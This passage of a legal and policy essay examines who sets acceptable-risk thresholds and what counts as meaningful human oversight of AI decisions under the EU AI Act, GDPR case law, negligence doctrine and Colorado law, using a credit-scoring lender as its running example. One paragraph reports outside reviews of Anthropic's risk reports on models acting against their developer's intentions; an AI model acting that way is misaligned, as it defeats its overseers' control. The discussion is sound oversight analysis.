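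Two suppliers of scoring systems might each assess 20,000 creditworthy people a year. If one sets the criterion that its system may wrongly refuse at most 1% of them and the other allows 5%, the first would tolerate 200 wrong refusals a year and the second 1,000. Both criteria are objective in the sense that a tester can check whether the system meets them. If the final standard adds no stricter limit, both suppliers could follow it and claim the presumption of conformity.

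The draft does restrict the provider. The provider must document how it sets its criteria and take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the draft defines as what people currently accept as good practice in technology. The second requirement would make it hard for a provider to defend an error rate far above everyone else's. But if the whole industry tolerates a 5% error rate, that rate may become good practice without anyone outside the industry having agreed to it. An annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights is probably the part most relevant to refused borrowers, but it is informative, so providers do not have to follow it.

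Legislators wrote "acceptable" and expected standards to supply the detail. The committee wrote a procedure and left the provider to decide what level of risk is acceptable, which it already had to do under Article 9. Because human oversight need only be commensurate with the risks, a provider that accepts 1,000 wrong refusals as a small residual risk can also justify lighter review of the refusals. Unlike before the standard existed, the provider may now have a legal presumption on its side.

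The committee's choice not to set a level is defensible, because the same document has to work for every high-risk system and no single error rate would suit them all. The draft builds on product-safety practice and takes its definition of a risk management file from the standard for medical devices. Medical device manufacturers also set their own criteria, which has led to a separate dispute. JTC 21 could still require an outside body to approve AI providers' criteria, or require providers to publish them, without choosing a number itself.

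### Why expertise does not settle acceptability

Experts can estimate what will happen if the lender changes its cut-off score. For example, a lower cut-off might spare 300 creditworthy people a refusal each year and lead to 80 more defaults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how one weighs the harm to a family that can't get a loan against the harm to a family that takes on a debt it can't repay, and on who should pay for the defaults. A statistician's training doesn't give her a better claim than a borrower to decide this.

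Veale and Borgesius made a version of this objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They expected much of the real rule-making to happen in standardisation, and doubted that CEN and CENELEC, which had little experience of fundamental rights, were suited to making the value judgments involved. prEN 18228 partly confirms their prediction. The important choice did reach the committee, but the committee passed it on to companies, which have even less of a mandate to make it.

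In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that judgements about acceptable risk need civic legitimacy, meaning that regulators should guide or take part in them and the people affected by the risks should have a meaningful say. They accept companies managing risk, since somebody has to do the work for each system, but they are concerned that the public has no reason to accept a company's judgement as its own, however sincere and careful that judgement is.

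There is also a practical reason to include the people who bear the risk. Refused applicants know how a week's delay affects someone behind on the rent, and whether people in their position ever use an appeal form. A supplier that leaves them out may rate a harm as minor because its staff have never met anyone who suffered it.

The case for standards bodies is stronger where politicians can decide the values and leave engineers to write the tests, as with the format of a log. It is weaker for a test of oversight, because whoever decides that officers must catch 80% of planted errors also decides that missing 20% is tolerable. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, finds the same problem in the draft standard on bias, which will help determine what counts as fair. In its checklist, the Commission tells drafters to avoid interpreting the law,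 but nobody can turn "effective" into a test without interpreting it.

### Who sits on the committee

If value judgements in standards are unavoidable, it matters who makes them. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting and studied public documents. It reported that large technology companies were deeply involved, and that independent experts and civil society were outnumbered and short of money.

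The Commission points to a survey, launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and outsiders can do little to check them. The survey results are behind a login on an internal platform, and the membership list there shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. The "independents" may include consultants with industry clients, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose whom they represent. A count of members also doesn't show who writes the text, and few charities can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years, as a company can.

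A better answer for supporters of the system is that some organisations take part on behalf of the public. EU law gives a formal role to four of them, which represent trade unions, consumers, small businesses and environmental groups. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning. The trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and Small Business Standards chairs the working group on risk management. Equinet (the European network of equality bodies), the children's rights charity 5Rights and the non-profit Algorithm Audit also take part.

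These organisations can notice a bad clause early and argue against it, and a persistent objection has some influence in a committee that works by consensus. But their influence is limited. Only the national members take part in the formal vote, and the EU funding of about €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation has to cover all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

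It also defends the central role of industry, because the work needs technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards. That is a convincing argument when deciding how to build a working override function. But when deciding how many wrong refusals are acceptable, being the main user of the standard is closer to a conflict of interest. The Commission has stricter rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no such conflict. It rejects those rules for JTC 21 because they would exclude companies that provide AI systems. That is a fair reason to let the companies take part, but a much weaker reason to keep their names from the public.

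### The courts and the Ombudsman

Private organisations write harmonised standards, but the Court of Justice has treated the standards as part of EU law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued the supplier of stone that had swelled under the floors of a Dublin youth centre and damaged the building. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard for such material. The Court held that it could, because the Commission had requested the standard, monitored its drafting and published its reference in the Official Journal.

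The Court also held that the Irish courts, applying national sales law, could find the stone unfit for its purpose even if it met the standard. The presumption of conformity therefore has limits. A supplier that follows a standard on human oversight will have a strong position with the market surveillance authority, but it may still lose a dispute under another law.

If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them. But CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards for income and have long relied on copyright to do so. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission because there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. Someone who is refused a loan should therefore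 be able to get the final oversight standard from the Commission for free, once the Commission has cited it.

The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It argues that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the public has no comparable right to see drafts, minutes or agendas, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. This is a defensible reading of the judgment, but working groups chose, long before any citation, to let providers set their own acceptability criteria. By the time the public has a right to see the text, it will be too late to argue about that choice.

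Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy in July 2025, and she opened an inquiry that September. In an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes, agendas and lists of participants.

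The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had properly reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The critics did not establish that the Commission had failed in its duties, but the Ombudsman, an independent official, agreed with them that the process should be more open.

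### What the Commission can do about a weak standard

The system's strongest safeguard is the Commission's power to refuse to cite a standard. The Commission has already rejected the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management under the Act, concluding that it rested on a different idea of risk. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in progress and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements.

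prEN 18228 could fail one criterion on the same checklist, which is that a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A provider that may choose between 1% and 5% seems to have a good deal of room. The Commission could reply that the choice isn't arbitrary if the provider has to justify it by a documented process. It could also conclude that the draft reflects the Act faithfully, since Article 9 doesn't specify a level of risk either. The Commission would then have nothing to correct, because it reviews standards against the law and can't rewrite their technical content.

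An official who has doubts about a late standard will also be under pressure to approve it. If the Commission rejected a standard in the middle of 2027, suppliers of credit-scoring systems would have to meet Article 14 from that December without one. Companies would complain and probably ask for another delay.

Article 41 offers a solution by allowing the Commission to write common specifications when suitable standards are missing. These are the Commission's own technical rules, and they carry the same presumption of conformity. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, has suggested using them for safety and fundamental rights concerns that the standards fail to address. It also proposed a benchmarking institute to take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. For credit scoring, a common specification could set a maximum rate of wrong refusals or say who must approve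 the provider's criteria. Officials whom a parliament can question would then be responsible for the choice.

In February 2026 the Commission was not planning to write common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill gaps with guidance, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its October 2026 proposal to reform standard-setting would clarify when it may use common specifications.

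After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can still lodge a formal objection. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, so objectors have to persuade the same institution that approved the standard.

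## The case for companies setting the line and auditors checking it

The draft standard prEN 18228 leaves each provider to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Article 26 of the AI Act leaves each deployer to organise its own reviewers. There is a good argument for leaving these decisions to the organisation that runs the system, as long as it writes down its reasons and somebody independent checks them. The organisation knows where the system makes mistakes, what its staff can do and how much a mistake harms its customers. A legislator or a committee would have to ask it for most of this information.

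Suppose the consumer lender reviews last year's complaints and finds that most of the wrong refusals it knows about were just below the cut-off score. About 50 of its 300 daily refusals fall in that band. Its two officers could read those 50 files, plus ten picked at random from the other 250. They have 840 minutes a day between them, so each file would get 14 minutes. If they had to read every refusal, each would get less than three. Complaints are a biased source because many people never complain, but the random files help correct for that. After 20 working days the officers will have read 200 of them, enough to notice if wrong refusals are also common far from the cut-off.

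The lender can also change this arrangement within days if the supplier updates the model and it starts making mistakes in different cases, whereas amending a statute or a European standard would take years.

A written threshold also gives outsiders something definite to check. Once the lender has committed to 14 minutes a file, an auditor can compare that commitment with the system's records almost as easily as she could check a fixed rule. The lender can hardly complain that the threshold was unclear or unsuitable, because it wrote it.

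But the lender has a financial reason to set a low threshold, so the argument depends on the auditor judging whether the threshold is defensible as well as whether the staff keep to it.

### Who checks what under the AI Act

For credit scoring and most other high-risk uses, the supplier's own conformity assessment is the only check the Act requires before sale. Under Article 43, the supplier confirms that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, including Article 14, and verifies that it designed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, and no one outside the company has to read the documentation unless an authority later asks for it.

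Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved to carry out assessments. The Commission has so far cited only the standard on quality management, so these providers would currently need a notified body. AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I generally goes through the assessment that product law already requires, which often involves a notified body.

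Market surveillance authorities step in after a system is sold. For a regulated lender, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor, which can demand documents and order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request the technical file and ask a market surveillance authority to organise testing. But these powers do not create a tribunal that could halt a system on fundamental rights grounds alone (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

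These checks mostly concern the provider. The Act doesn't require anyone independent to examine the lender's threshold, whereas New York City requires an outside bias audit of some hiring tools. The Act also doesn't require anyone to visit the lender to check whether its fundamental rights assessment describes oversight accurately. The case for company-set thresholds therefore depends on either a new law requiring audits or lenders paying for them voluntarily, perhaps because an insurer or investor insists.

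### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues describe a continuum of methods that an auditor who did visit the lender could use. At one end is a checklist based on Article 14, with items such as whether the officers know about automation bias, whether they had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. At the other end is an experiment in which the officers oversee the system for a set time while the auditor records whether they notice its mistakes and override them correctly.

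A checklist is cheap to use, and an auditor can apply the same one to fifty lenders. But officers could pass every item without ever reading a file. Making the list longer helps only to a degree. Langer and colleagues note that the possible requirements are endless, since an auditor could add particular skills or a maximum shift length, each in any amount of detail. It's also unclear how often the auditor should repeat the check.

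An experiment provides evidence of whether the officers' intervention works. It can also compare arrangements, for example by testing whether officers catch more mistakes when the screen explains the score. But it takes a lot of the officers' time. If the auditor plants one wrong refusal in every 20 files, to avoid making the officers unusually suspicious, the officers must read 2,000 files to meet 100 planted mistakes. At 14 minutes a file, that takes both officers about 33 working days.

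With only 20 planted mistakes, the test would take less than a week. But if the officers caught 14 of them, the plausible range for their true catch rate would run from about 48% to 85%, which covers both poor and fairly good reviewers. The auditor could save labour by mixing the planted files into the officers' ordinary work, because they have to read the real files anyway. She would still need a month and a half, 100 convincing fake applications and someone who understands experiments on people.

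The results may not transfer either. The catch rate for these two officers is weak evidence of how another lender's staff would perform, and if one of the two resigns, half of the people tested are gone. Langer and colleagues add that it's hard to decide whether a software update calls for a new test, and that reliable conclusions often need several studies.

They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. That would save money, but a lender with perfect paperwork and inattentive officers would clearly pass the checklist, so its officers would never be tested. It would be safer to also test officers at a random sample of the lenders that pass.

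Langer and colleagues warn that a firm can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight, and this applies especially to audits. If an auditor asks a manager in December why officers read only one refusal in ten, the manager will have found a reason by then. Requiring the lender to record its target beforehand would help a good deal. If the lender wrote in January that officers must catch 80% of planted mistakes and they caught 55%, it would struggle to claim that nobody could have done better. But if it had written 50%, it would have passed, and the Act contains no figure the auditor could use to show that 50% is too low.

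### What the certifier missed in the breast implant case

An outside check can also fail because the checker doesn't look in the right place. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as the notified body for its breast implants. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice. It never inspected the business records or had the implants inspected. In 2010, the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

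Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. The manufacturer was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. The appeal court rejected her claim, partly because it considered regular announced visits sufficient when nobody suspected a problem. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked for an interpretation of the EU directive on medical devices.

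The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But it had to stay alert and act with due diligence. If evidence indicated that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court accepted that certifiers need some discretion, but thought their duties would mean nothing if they could ignore such evidence.

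The Court also held that the purpose of notified bodies is to protect patients, but left national law to decide when a patient can claim compensation from one. National courts had already disagreed. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reported that a French court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but that no German court that had dealt with the matter until then had done so.

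The duty to act on evidence has limited force, because a certifier that never examines a company's records is unlikely to find any. EU law on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. Where the AI Act involves a notified body, it requires periodic audits and allows extra tests, but it doesn't require unannounced visits.

At the lender, the equivalent of PIP's invoices would be the software's records of when officers opened and closed each file. If officers closed most files within 20 seconds, an auditor could find that out in an afternoon, however good the written policy was. She would have to visit more than once a year, though, because a lender that keeps its logs only for the Act's minimum of six months could have deleted half the year's records before an annual visit.

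### How company practice can become the legal standard

Even a diligent auditor needs some idea of what good oversight looks like, and she may get it from the companies she audits. The sociologist Lauren Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for the general process in which organisations help shape the content of the laws that are supposed to regulate them.

Her main example was US civil rights law, which prohibited discrimination at work but did not specify which procedures an employer needed. Employers responded by creating grievance procedures, anti-discrimination policies and equal opportunity offices, which their lawyers assured them would help protect them in court. As these measures spread, judges began to treat their existence as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, even though many did little to prevent discrimination.

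Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, where a judge inferred from a policy or procedure that an employer had not discriminated, without seriously examining whether it was adequate. Deference rose in the district courts from between 20% and 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s to more than 35% by 1999, and in the appeal courts from none before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

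*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to study who won, controlling for the judge's politics, the plaintiff's characteristics and the type of case. Each policy or procedure to which a judge deferred cut the employee's odds of winning anything to about a third of what they would otherwise have been, so an even chance became about one in four. Deference hurt employees' chances almost as much as a judge's finding, after real scrutiny, that the procedure was adequate.

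In one New York case they describe, the employer's policy required an employee to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused, and gave no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged this but still ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

A market surveillance authority could come to treat a lender's training certificates and signed oversight policy in much the same way. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), which examines AI governance inside companies, concludes that AI policy is already subject to legal endogeneity. It also draws on privacy law research showing that regulators have increasingly accepted symbolic structures as evidence of compliance when they have no specific requirements to apply.

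The American evidence has limits. A judge may decide for the employer first and cite the grievance procedure afterwards to justify the decision, and Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions can't show whether this happened. But they found the same pattern in a group of rulings where the law forbade judges to draw inferences against the employee, which makes deliberate justification less likely. Some company procedures are also effective. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which hiring and promotion targets raised the number of women and minorities in management when employers were accountable for meeting them.

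The theory also may not fully apply to human intervention in AI. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when they had to rule on things they could not observe, such as an employer's motives. An auditor, however, can observe whether credit officers catch planted mistakes. Companies will find it harder to pass off a policy document as effective oversight if authorities ask for those results. If authorities ask only for documents, the American experience is a fairly good guide to what will happen. The lender's duties don't apply until December 2027, so there are no enforcement decisions to study yet. Early decisions that rejected well-documented arrangements because the reviewers missed too many mistakes would count against the theory.

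### Developers of the most capable models

Companies that build the most capable AI models already set many of their own criteria for acceptable risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define and justify how they will decide whether a model's systemic risks, such as large-scale help with biological weapons, are acceptable. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles that a provider must assign under the code: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Because the provider assigns all four itself, an independent check has to come from outside the company.

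Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the risk reports that Anthropic writes under its own framework. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developer's intentions was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It found the company's report far from adequate for ruling out such behaviour. The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. Five days before they published the review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's.

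Giving reviewers more access did not let the public see more of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could freely share their main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it could help other AI developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Outsiders can therefore learn that the reviewers doubt Anthropic's judgement about its threshold, but they can't examine most of the evidence that would show who is right.

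## The case for letting courts decide what is reasonable

A court can decide how much human intervention was enough after hearing the facts of a case, whereas legislators, standards committees and companies have to set a threshold before they have seen the cases it will apply to. If a refused applicant sued the consumer lender, a judge could find out how long the officer had the file open, what she saw on her screen, what the lender knew about the system's mistakes and what a better review would have cost. Supporters of this approach argue that nobody can list every use of AI in advance. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, for example, had no rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

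Courts also have long experience with words like "reasonable". In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the fire destroyed the cottages. The farmer argued that he had used his best judgement. The court held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent person, although no statute specified how to build a haystack. Judges have since applied much the same standard to railways, surgery and factory work.

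The person who was harmed can also often start the case herself, without waiting for a busy authority to take an interest. The judge who hears the case, unlike the lender, doesn't have to pay for the lender's officers.

### What judges weigh

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Judges in English-speaking countries weigh the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions, and how much the precautions would reduce an activity's usefulness. A few English cases from the 1950s show how each factor can decide the result.

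In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman on the road outside a ground. Balls had reached the road only about six times in thirty years, so the club was not liable. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), a mechanic with one good eye lost it at work. He was no more likely to be injured than his colleagues, but losing an eye was much worse for him, so his employer should have given him goggles. In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), a worker slipped on a flooded factory floor after the owner had spread sawdust over most of it. The House of Lords did not expect the owner to close the factory. In *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), a loose jack injured a fireman who was on his way to free a trapped woman. The fire service had no suitable vehicle available, and the court accepted the risk because a life was at stake.

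A judge would ask the same questions about the lender's two officers: how often the system wrongly refuses people, what a refusal does to them, what more careful review would cost, and whether it would delay loans for everyone else. The "reasonably practicable" test in workplace safety law involves similar considerations.

### A second reviewer under the Hand formula

The American judge Learned Hand expressed part of this test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose and sunk in New York harbour while the man in charge was ashore, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept somebody on board. Hand reasoned that someone should take a precaution when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L), or B < P × L.

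In an invented example, the lender's officers read 12,500 refusals close to the cut-off score each year and miss 200 wrong ones. Each wrong refusal costs the applicant 1,000 on average, perhaps because they have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. A second reviewer would cost 60,000 a year. If she caught 40% of the refusals the officers missed, she would prevent 80,000 of harm a year. That is more than she would cost, so the lender should hire her.

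P has to be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. The 200 missed refusals cost applicants 200,000 in total, but the second officer doesn't catch all of them. If she mostly copied the first officer and caught only 10%, she would prevent 20,000 of harm, and the lender could reasonably do without her. She is worth her salary only if she catches at least 30%.

The precaution's effect on the activity's usefulness can also change the answer. Suppose the second reading delays each of these decisions by a day, which costs each applicant 2. This raises the burden by 25,000 to 85,000, and the precaution is no longer required even if she catches 40%.

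A judge can use the formula to decide what evidence to ask for, but somebody still has to measure the catch rate. Somebody must also put a value on the harm done when a family is wrongly refused a loan, and a judge has no better mandate to set that value than a standards committee does.

The privacy and AI lawyer Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, raises a harder problem. If a hospital buys a system because it detects patterns in scans that doctors can't see, a doctor can't verify its output however long she looks. Htin concludes that B, the burden of taking precautions, then approaches infinity, and a court might find that nobody was negligent. That conclusion seems hasty. Checking each scan by eye is useless, but the hospital could still compare the system's past results with later biopsies, or decide not to use it, and a court can consider those precautions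 too.

Negligence law works better for hospitals and vehicles than for the lender. Courts in England and the United States are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, and a lender generally has no duty to lend. An applicant who is refused a loan would more likely rely on discrimination law or, in Europe, on data protection law.

### How Europe interpreted "based solely on automated processing"

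The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the best test so far of how such a phrase gets its meaning. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The Article doesn't specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated.

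Europe's data protection authorities gave the first answer in guidelines they finalised in February 2018. Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must review it and consider all the relevant data. For example, an employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people, without any actual influence on the result, would not count.

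In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's staff had intervened enough when the company closed the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that employees on a specialist risk team investigated and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this as human intervention in 2021. The appeal court disagreed and considered the employees' role little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what they contributed or how qualified they were, and had not spoken to the drivers before deciding.

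The AI Act's rule on biometric matches also requires two people, but the Uber ruling suggests that a court may not accept two signatures as enough. It also matters that Uber had to produce the evidence, because the drivers could hardly have known what its risk team did. Uber lost when it did not explain the team's work.

On the same day, the court ruled in a case involving Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola's software gave each driver a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, which influenced the rides it offered them. The court also treated this as automated decision-making, because Ola had not shown that people played a meaningful part in the decisions.

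In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay, and a bank's staff decided whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that only the bank made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The bank employee's formal power to decide therefore did not take the score outside Article 22.

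Without the judgment, the agency could have avoided Article 22 because the bank made the decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. But "draws strongly" is another relative standard. If the lender's officers follow the system in 295 of 300 cases, they presumably draw strongly on it. It is less clear whether a court would reach the same conclusion if they followed it in 200.

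The Court's main ruling on the subject in 2025, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), concerned a mobile phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Such explanations may help people prove that nobody reviewed their case, but the ruling did not settle how much human review is enough.

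In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to let a company rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so the case law on token reviewers would still matter. The EU does not seem to have enacted the proposal by early December 2026.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has described how human review fails in practice. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) offers no legal interpretation, but a judge could learn a good deal from its examples:

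- In Polish job centres between 2014 and 2019, advisers could override a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups. They had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.
- In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices to welfare recipients. Many sent them out without proper review, because their targets rewarded the number of notices.
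- Police in Durham, England, made the final decision on whether a suspect went to court or to a rehabilitation programme, but frequently followed a risk score.
- Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk system in 95% of cases, according to an external audit. The EDPS accepts that this might reflect justified trust, but considers it a reason to ask whether the officers were exercising judgement of their own.

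The EDPS draws on earlier research to list four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a means of intervening, the relevant information, real freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. The 2018 guidelines cover most of the first three. Robodebt would have failed the fourth, because staff had the formal power to stop a notice but their employer rewarded them for sending it. The EDPS also recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

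The court rulings and the EDPS's examples broadly suggest that a review counts as human intervention if the reviewer could have changed the result and had the knowledge and evidence to do so. This guidance is useful, and the courts reached it without a definition from the legislature. But the lender still can't use it to work out whether three minutes per refusal is enough.

### When an order to be reasonable is too vague to enforce

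A court can judge that somebody's past conduct was unreasonable, but it may be unable to enforce an order to behave reasonably in future. The leading American example is a data security case involving LabMD, a medical testing company that had exposed a file with the details of about 9,300 patients through a file-sharing program on an employee's computer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered LabMD to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cease and Desist Order*.

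In June 2018, a federal appeals court cancelled the order at LabMD's request, in an opinion by Judge Tjoflat, *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. The order told LabMD to replace its whole programme to meet what the court called "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness", but did not tell it to stop any specific act. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a business-friendly advocacy group, explains that the FTC can enforce an order only with clear and convincing evidence that the company broke it, and that the court thought the FTC could never produce such evidence with a standard this vague.

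Suppose an authority orders the lender to "maintain reasonable human review", then complains a year later that officers spend three minutes on a file and should spend ten. The lender's expert testifies that three minutes is enough. To punish the lender, the judge would have to add a ten-minute requirement that the order never contained. If this happened repeatedly, the judge would end up running the lender's review department, which is close to what the court in *LabMD* worried about.

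According to Justia's summary of *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the court assumed, for the sake of argument, that LabMD's negligent failure to maintain reasonable security was an unfair practice. So it did not decide that "reasonable" is too vague for judging what a company has already done. The FTC responded by writing more specific security orders. An authority could do the same for human review. It could find that the lender's past practice was unreasonable, then order the lender to give its officers the payslips and ten minutes per file. The lender would then have a fixed rule, but the rule would come after the harm and would not bind anyone else.

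### Colorado's "reasonable care"

Colorado came closest to writing the negligence test into an AI law. Its 2024 act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The duty never took effect, because the legislature delayed the act until 30 June 2026 and replaced it before that date (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Elon Musk's xAI had also sued to block the act, and the federal government had joined the suit (Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*).

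The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, counts the duty of care among the "vague standards" that the legislature removed. No court ever applied the duty, so nobody knows whether judges would have given it a workable meaning. Its history shows that companies and politicians may not be willing to wait for judges to do so.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed on 14 May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. If an automated system materially influences a decision that goes against a consumer, she can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider relevant and available primary evidence, and have enough information to understand the system's output and limits. The reviewer must not "default to the system output". These requirements are more detailed than "reasonable care", but companies owe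 the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so how many people get one still depends on a relative standard.

A Colorado lender could meet this duty with very few staff. If it refused 300 applicants a day and 5% asked for a review, two officers sharing the 15 files would have 56 minutes for each. The other 285 applicants would get no review, including those who didn't realise the system had made a mistake.

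The state's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January to fill in the details. The August draft would bar the reviewer from using automated decision-making technology to help with the review and give the company 45 days to finish it, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. The law firm Seyfarth adds that the draft lists factors for judging commercial reasonableness and presumes in some cases that a company should provide the review. The attorney general would therefore decide in advance much of what the 2024 act left to courts.

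A revised draft from October presumes that a system's output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person affected, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the result. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A careful reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the system would trigger the presumption.

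Crenshaw is right that a reviewer's agreement with the output doesn't prove that she relied on it. But the company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that she independently examined substantial information, and it has the records that would prove this. The Amsterdam court put Uber in much the same position. Crenshaw is less convincing when he writes that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the output. The statute also requires her to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output.

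Courts will get few chances to interpret the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to fix a correctable violation before enforcement. Refused applicants can still sue under anti-discrimination law, and the court must then divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed.

### Late rulings and early precedents

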